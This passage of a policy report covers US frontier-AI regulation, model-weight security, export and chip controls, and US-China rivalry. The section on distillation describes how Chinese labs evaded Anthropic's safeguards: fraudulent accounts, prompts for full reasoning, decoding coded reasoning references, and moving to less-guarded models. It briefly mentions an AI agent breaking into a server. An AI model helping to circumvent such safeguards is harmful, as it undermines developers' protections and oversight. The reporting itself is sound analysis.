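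The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", the danger that they would reach the wrong users. Newsday reported that Fable 5 became widely available again, but that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations the government had approved.

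Commerce had in effect punished Anthropic without first publishing a standard. Anthropic responded immediately, but the order didn't tell labs which defences to build. It also concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic could have obeyed it fully while a spy copied the weights.

### Who would write the standard and inspect the labs

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, is an obvious candidate to write and enforce a security standard, but its $10 million budget is only about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Most federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year, and labs can offer experienced specialists several times that. Even at $200,000 each, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for only 50 specialists. Anthropic moved more than twice that many people to safety and security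 work in November.

CAISSI has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Although some industry lobbying has worked against CAISSI, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

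### The autumn accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

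Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be policing each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Labs can't easily police each other's security, because they see very little of each other's defences. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies could choose lenient ones. The controls it lists concern dangerous abilities and models that break into other people's systems, but do not specifically address people who break into labs.

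On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines are not legally binding. But once auditors are working inside the labs, the government could more easily ask them to check defences against theft too.

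### The bills before Congress

Congress could give a regulator power over all frontier labs, but many of its committees share jurisdiction over AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI. They split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Buchanan reported that the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on AI legislation because its members could not agree on a package. Members of Congress then spent much of the autumn campaigning for the November elections.

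The rules for the most powerful models are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The Act's requirements depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess labs. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported.

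Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill. Labs would have to adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and competing assessors could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. The assessors would then have to judge whether, for example, SL3 was adequate for a particular model.

Fathom also wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. This is especially important for theft, because a lab with weak defences may not pose an imminent risk of catastrophe on any given day, and suspending its work after a theft would be too late.

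Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table gives the likely consequences for security against theft.

| Proposal | Distinctive terms | Consequence for security |
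|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Labs would not have to reach a fixed security level |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Officials might demand better security, but only after training had produced weights worth stealing |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders | Evaluators might notice weak defences, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

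Even a law that passed quickly would be slow to improve security. If the SAFE AI Act became law in mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028. A lab that waited until then to start building a shielded data centre would not have one for years.

Labs have also tried to influence the legislation directly. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

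An evaluator that depends on labs for business has a reason to be lenient. Licensing evaluators could make their evaluations more honest, because a lenient evaluator would risk losing its licence. Requiring officials to get a court's approval would make it harder for them to abuse their power, but would also slow them down in an emergency.

### What state and European laws already require

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the US federal government. Their laws cover security against theft but largely let labs decide how strong that security should be.

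| Law | Security duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the lab protects unreleased weights | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
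| EU AI Act | Adequately protect the most capable models and the physical infrastructure they run on | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's framework rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not set a minimum security level. Labs have a reason to promise less, because a lab that promises SL4 measures and leaves some out may break the law, while one that promises basic measures and carries them out can comply.

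The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must say which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for states. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers. The code lists measures such as background checks on people with access to the weights, but a company may use others that achieve the same goal. Meta declined to sign, so it must show its compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

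The size of the fine affects whether a lab has reason to obey. The hypothetical lab in the Gordon-Loeb example would be $468 million worse off if it spent as much on security as the public wanted, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. If the lab had $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. That would be enough if the lab were certain to be caught, but with a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only $300 million.

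Congress may still change the state rules. Saxena reported that the draft law Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have moved frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. But the December proposals would leave stronger state laws in force.

### What made security rules work in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time. Because there was little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, the study is better evidence of what makes companies follow rules than of which rules prevent attacks.

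Companies followed the rules more consistently when the overseer had enough staff and authority, the requirements were clear, someone independent checked compliance, and violations had consequences. Enforcement is especially strong in nuclear power, because a plant can't operate without a licence, which the regulator can suspend. The regulator also requires plants to report security problems and concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems.

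Health care shows what happens when a government has too few inspectors. The government's rules on patient data cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30% while complaints and breaches rose, and at one point there were only 60 investigators. For years the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began checking a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

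The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors that certified their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login, which RAND expects of AI labs even at its lowest security level, SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. But outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some approved scanning tools for payment card security missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

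Chemical plants had more flexible rules. The government set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft, and each site proposed its own way to meet them, which inspectors then reviewed. This let a university laboratory secure one building without fencing the whole campus. But the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and some sites found the guidance irrelevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules.

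AI's one advantage over these industries is that it has few frontier labs. If CAISSI could afford 50 inspectors, it could assign eight to each of six labs. They could get to know each lab's systems and approve a security plan suited to it. The main disadvantages are that AI security has no widely accepted technical standard yet, and that labs do not need an operating licence that a regulator could revoke.

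Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that would deal with some of these problems. All covered labs would have to meet basic rules at roughly SL3. Those that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations would also need a plan to stop state attackers, and government teams would test their defences. A lab with a critical weakness would have 30 days to fix it. If it missed that deadline, it could face a fine of $10 million plus $5 million a day, and the regulator could halt its training.

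The study also suggests capping fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. For the hypothetical lab with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million, less than the $468 million it would lose by complying. The power to halt training would therefore probably do more than fines to make the lab comply, especially if it had a close rival.

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend this law over lighter approaches, such as making security a condition of federal contracts, leaving certification to an industry body, or having the government cooperate with labs voluntarily. They expect mandatory rules to produce the strongest security but also to burden labs the most. The choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think a stolen model would be.

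### The case against haste

Badly written rules can make security worse. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies may treat detailed requirements as a checklist and assume they are safe once they have completed it. Outdated rules also use up money and staff that could have gone to better defences. Broad goals go out of date more slowly than detailed instructions, but inspectors need more skill to judge whether a lab has met them, and the government lacks skilled inspectors.

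Even the rule for which developers to regulate can go out of date. SB 53 and the law sketched in the RAND study both set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. That model would fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous.

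Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Start-ups told researchers that federal security requirements were a significant barrier to defence work. This is less of a problem for rules that apply only to frontier labs, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford SL3. Secrecy makes the problem worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wanted the White House to publish its August framework. Critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the secrecy could give some companies a head start. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

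The most serious objection is that security rules could give the government too much power. An official who can halt a lab's training because of weak security could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, such as the one over military use of Anthropic's models. The June export order showed how quickly the government can restrict a model without publishing its reasons. According to AP, the White House has since asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring it more influence and money.

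Opponents of regulation also argue that strict rules would help China. Even if that is true of rules that slow research, a government could start with a narrower rule. It could require each large lab to state which attackers it can stop, and let licensed assessors test that claim and publish a simple rating. Under this rule, a lab could improve its defences without waiting for officials to update a list of approved measures, and officials would not need the power to switch off its models.

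## How rivalry between the United States and China favours restriction

Rivalry with China is both the strongest argument for guarding American AI models and the usual argument against any rule that slows American labs down. Officials who fear that China will catch up want to stop Chinese labs from copying American models, but they also want American labs to move as fast as they can.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Chen and Li (2026) reported the remark in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that also makes programmes about AI, quotes his remark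 as a simple statement of the case against slowing down.

Amodei shares the fear but draws a different conclusion. In July he wrote on Anthropic's website that he worried most about an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it to gain permanent military superiority. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on distillation, but he also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model.

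Rivalry makes it easiest to agree on rules that restrict outsiders. Chip controls hurt Chinese labs, foreign data centres and chip sellers, but they don't slow American labs. A rule requiring SL5 would keep out Chinese spies but also delay American research, so fear of China is a reason both to support it and to oppose it. This helps explain why the US government has left the protection of model weights largely voluntary but has written a rule on access to American chips that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts at 132 pages. The June order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models also fits this pattern.

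### The dispute over distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. Kratsios accepted that ordinary distillation was legitimate, but promised that the government would share information about the covert campaigns with American labs, help them build defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable.

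The memo came weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing (Semafor) and announced no sanctions (The Next Web, 2026). The day before the memo, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of companies that extract abilities from American models and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). In July Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

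Anthropic's figures have grown since February, when it counted 16 million exchanges by three Chinese labs. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven labs and gave totals for five.

| Lab | Exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
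| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so the daily rates are closer than the totals are. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. In each request, it told Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

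Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Anthropic thinks one of these customers probably had links to the Chinese army. He believed he was using Moonshot's Kimi model when he uploaded data on one person's movements from a surveillance archive that covered hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot sent this data to Anthropic, an American company.

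Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but outsiders can't check which lab was behind which accounts. The figures measure how many answers the labs took, but not how much their models improved as a result. Just Security notes that the public evidence does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work.

On 8 September the NSA and two other US agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as Chen and Li reported. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. In July they told American counterparts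 they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives examples of the alleged double standard. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers noticed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. These examples are a good reply to anyone who calls all distillation theft, but a weaker one to Anthropic's complaint, which describes false identities and stolen credit cards. Cursor used weights that Moonshot had published.

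### Why guarding weights does not stop distillation

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent it. Some copiers can get those answers without an account. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this is much harder to prevent, because the people in those conversations were legitimate users.

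Labs therefore have to make the answers themselves less useful to copiers. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Copiers have found ways round some of these measures. Claude used to return a coded reference to its full reasoning so that later requests could look it up. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

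Copiers can also respond to one lab's defences by turning to another lab. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 model, which it does not offer to the public. Withholding a model may be the surest defence, but the lab gives up most of that model's sales.

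### Chip controls and their reversals

Chips are easier to control than models because nobody can copy a chip by sending a file. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips use. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much available to use, partly because China gets many American chips.

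A thief needs chips to use what it steals, so chip controls can partly make up for weak security at the labs. However, a spy agency would not need many chips to run a few copies of a model for hacking.

The US government has changed course several times, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First sweeping restrictions on advanced chips for China |
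| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover the overseas operations of Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration extends licensing to the whole world and adds a control on exporting model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the January rule |
| December 2025 | Trump allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best |
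| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad and formally abolishes the January 2025 rule |

The H200 decision reversed the basic approach. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Fewer may have arrived, because Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect China's own chip industry.

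The decision not to enforce the 2025 rule meant that Chinese companies, which could not freely buy the best chips, could still rent them in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

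### The rules in force in December 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the government's answer to this renting. Together with older rules, it has these main effects:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced American chips to any company with headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going.
- Sellers also need one to supply a data centre anywhere that will give such companies a large amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue.
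- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because officials see a high risk of diversion there. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

The rule also removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The government had never enforced that control. American export law now covers chip rental in detail but no longer specifically controls the weights that labs train on those chips.

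On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba replied that the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The department gave no details of any violation by the subsidiary.

### What limits enforcement

Smuggling is the oldest weakness of chip export controls. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Members of another network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. The German investors' article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of smuggling,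 but told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

The new rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers. That may be difficult, since Anthropic found that the Chinese developer MiniMax was reselling access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it. A court might also reject the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power as a service was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

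Enforcement can still work. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

Commercial interests work against restriction. Huang wants to sell China more chips, arguing that this keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is in, but opposes a bill that would make such checks compulsory. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies, according to a New York Times finding cited by 80,000 Hours. He says ethics officials approved this.

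Tighter controls can also disrupt trade talks with Beijing and upset governments in South-East Asia that want data centres. The November rule came out days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, and officials disagreed about it. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies.

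The new rule's likely effect is large but not crippling. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2026. Before the rule, it expected China to add the equivalent of another 1.3 million in 2027, about half of that by renting abroad. If the rule stopped all the new renting and nothing replaced it, China would end 2027 with the equivalent of about 2.35 million chips instead of 3 million, roughly a fifth less.

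Chinese labs already report delays. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards had made distillation harder. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

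### How far behind Chinese models are

80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Researchers would expect a gap of about 13 months from computing power alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which helps Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips.

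Not everyone accepts this explanation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Fudan commentary gives examples of Chinese inventions, such as DeepSeek's methods for processing long texts more efficiently. Chinese labs could not have obtained these just by training on Claude's answers.

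Estimates of the gap also differ because they measure different things:

- Test scores may flatter a model that its developer distilled for exactly the skills that tests measure, such as coding.
- Training effort suggests a wider gap. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.
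- Usage can make China look ahead. By early September, Chinese models had led for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But low prices attract users as well as ability does.
- Revenue makes China look far behind, since its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Comparisons of public models also leave out the models labs use internally. If American labs keep new abilities to themselves for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guessed, and Chinese labs publish immediately, the true gap is between 9.5 and 15.5 months. The gap is smaller if Chinese labs also hold models back.

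The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model that is 3.5 months old. The gap then grows from 3.5 months to 9.5 months before the next release, with an average of 6.5. Two analysts using the same method on different dates could report very different figures. If the lab released a model only once a year, the gap would grow to 15.5 months before each release, with an average of 9.5.

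### Whether every month counts

A lead of 6.5 months is small enough for delays to matter. If all American labs waited six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the American labs would lose about a fifth of their lead. A full stop of 60 to 90 days would use up between 30% and 46% of it. Amodei's proposed law would shorten the lead by less, because it would only stop labs from using new models for AI research during those days.

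These calculations probably overstate the loss, because they assume that Chinese labs would progress just as fast without newer American models to copy. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. If he is right, Chinese labs would narrow the gap quickly at the start of an American pause, then more slowly as they ran out of things to copy.

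Better protection against copying could also let the United States slow down for safety and still keep its current lead. If distillation has cut that lead from 13 months to 6.5, halving its effect would restore more than three months, which is longer than a 90-day stop. The gain would be smaller if Chinese engineers did more to narrow the gap than the Institute for Progress credits them with, but losing a month of the lead to a safety rule is no worse than losing a month to copying.

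The US government's decisions suggest that it does not always treat every month of its lead over China as precious. It approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies. If most of them were as powerful as an H100, they would equal about half the computing power that China was expected to have at the end of 2026. Selling them might still be reasonable if it kept China dependent on American technology or helped a trade deal. But an official who accepts a smaller lead in return for those benefits can't consistently reject a safety rule just because it would shorten the lead by a few weeks.

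### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while most leading American labs keep theirs secret. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes openness as a way for developers that are behind to win trust and users at the expense of revenue. A foreign company that won't send its data to China can run a Chinese model on its own computers. Publishing also suits a lab that is short of chips, because users run the model on their own.

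Beijing gains influence when developers and companies use Chinese models. According to the Fudan commentary, developers had made more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by spring 2026, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama. Some American companies now depend on Chinese models, and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access.

The Chinese government also fears losing control of the technology. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of six AI technologies and requiring licences for 17 more. The licences would cover the weights and core training methods of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) or ranks among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had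 reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) cite a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who said that some of the listed technologies could help attackers disable vital infrastructure and that the government wanted AI to remain under human control. The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01, 2026) emphasises national advantage instead. It describes the listed technologies as China's core family assets and argues that controlling them gives China bargaining power against American chip restrictions.

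The draft would leave most openness in place, because it would exempt technology that is already public and automatically grant licences to labs that publish new weights. But the ministry could later make those licences harder to get. The list was still a draft on 17 November, although companies had needed to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. China has thus proposed controlling the export of weights at the same 10²⁶ threshold as the American control that Washington abolished a month later.

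### What open release does to the case for secrecy

If Chinese labs publish models that match American ones about six and a half months later, an American lab that guards its weights keeps those abilities from criminals and terrorists for only about that long. The delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to repair flaws that the new model would help attackers find. But a lab gains little by guarding a two-year-old model against foreign spies when anyone can download a better one, so it should spend most on protecting its newest models and the methods behind them.

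Chinese labs have no reason to guard weights they have already published, and American labs can study the designs. But the Chinese labs keep their training data and code private, so a rival can run and modify a published model without being able to build the next one.

The models China releases openly reveal little about what it may be keeping secret. Amodei warned that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Chinese labs may also stop publishing their best models if they become too dangerous or too profitable to give away, or if Beijing stops granting licences. Guarding American weights would then keep the models' abilities from criminals for much longer than half a year, and anyone who had relied on free Chinese models would have more reason to steal those weights.

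## What the United States and China could share, and why they rarely do

The United States and China would both suffer if terrorists got hold of a dangerous model, or if one country mistook an accident involving the other's AI for an attack. Each therefore has some reason to help the other prevent such disasters. But help with safety can also make a rival's AI more capable or give away secrets, and neither government controls how the other uses that help.

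### Which information would help a rival least

Researchers in the two countries already work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China has been American AI safety researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017. The two governments cooperate far less. To judge what rivals could safely work on, the paper asks four questions about each area:

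- Would the work make AI more capable everywhere?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system)?

Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas of cooperation less risky than the rest. One is verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The other is shared protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices. Shared computing facilities and joint testing are riskier. The ranking considers only the risks of cooperation, so the safest areas may not be the most useful.

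The table applies their reasoning to five candidates, starting with those that would help a rival's AI least.

| What a country could share | Help to the rival's AI | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Very little | Reveals mistakes and what unreleased models can do |
| Methods for securing models | Very little | Reveals weak points if too detailed |
| Verification methods | Little | Exposes hardware and site security; a rival could plant a backdoor |
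| Test results and methods | Little from scores, a lot from some methods | Exposes knowledge of weapons or cyber defences |
| Safety research | Anything from little to a great deal | A model that behaves better is often more useful too |

The two countries could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and whom to tell. This would mostly mean writing down what both sides already know. A warning about a real incident reveals more, because an account of how an agent broke into a server also shows what the agent can do. The governments could limit what they reveal by reporting which systems the incident affected and how to recognise it, without describing the model.

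The United States and China could share methods for securing models, much as countries wrote international standards for cryptographic equipment together while keeping their own designs secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar standards for protecting model weights, including ways for an outsider to confirm that a defence exists without seeing the weights. However, a government that relies on spies to follow its rival's progress has a reason not to help that rival keep spies out.

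Sharing test scores reveals little, but sharing the methods behind them can reveal valuable techniques. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they find can be used to improve it. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models. Tests for hacking ability, unlike most tests for false or biased answers, may also require secret knowledge.

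Safety research is the hardest kind to identify in advance as safe or unsafe to share. A technique that stops an AI from copying itself without permission might be safe to give away, but reinforcement learning from human feedback also made models more useful, so sharing it would have helped any competitor.

### The weapon-lock precedent

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet weapon fitted with one was less dangerous to Americans too, because a rogue officer couldn't fire it. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of American weapons. The United States didn't need to trust the Soviet Union to reciprocate, because it benefited either way.

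Some AI safety measures meet the same conditions. A procedure that requires two people to approve an agent's access to a power grid is easy to explain and reveals nothing about how the agent was trained. Many training methods don't meet the conditions because they are part of what makes a model valuable. Secure chip designs probably don't either, since explaining them could reveal details of hardware that Washington is trying to keep from China.

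Another weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that reliable control lets an army use its AI for more things, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. The precedent therefore supports sharing simple safeguards outside a model more than sharing ways to make the model itself obedient.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Information about how far each side has got can be dangerous even if it contains no technical secrets. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

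1. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its capability minus s, because safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity e is 1 if the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

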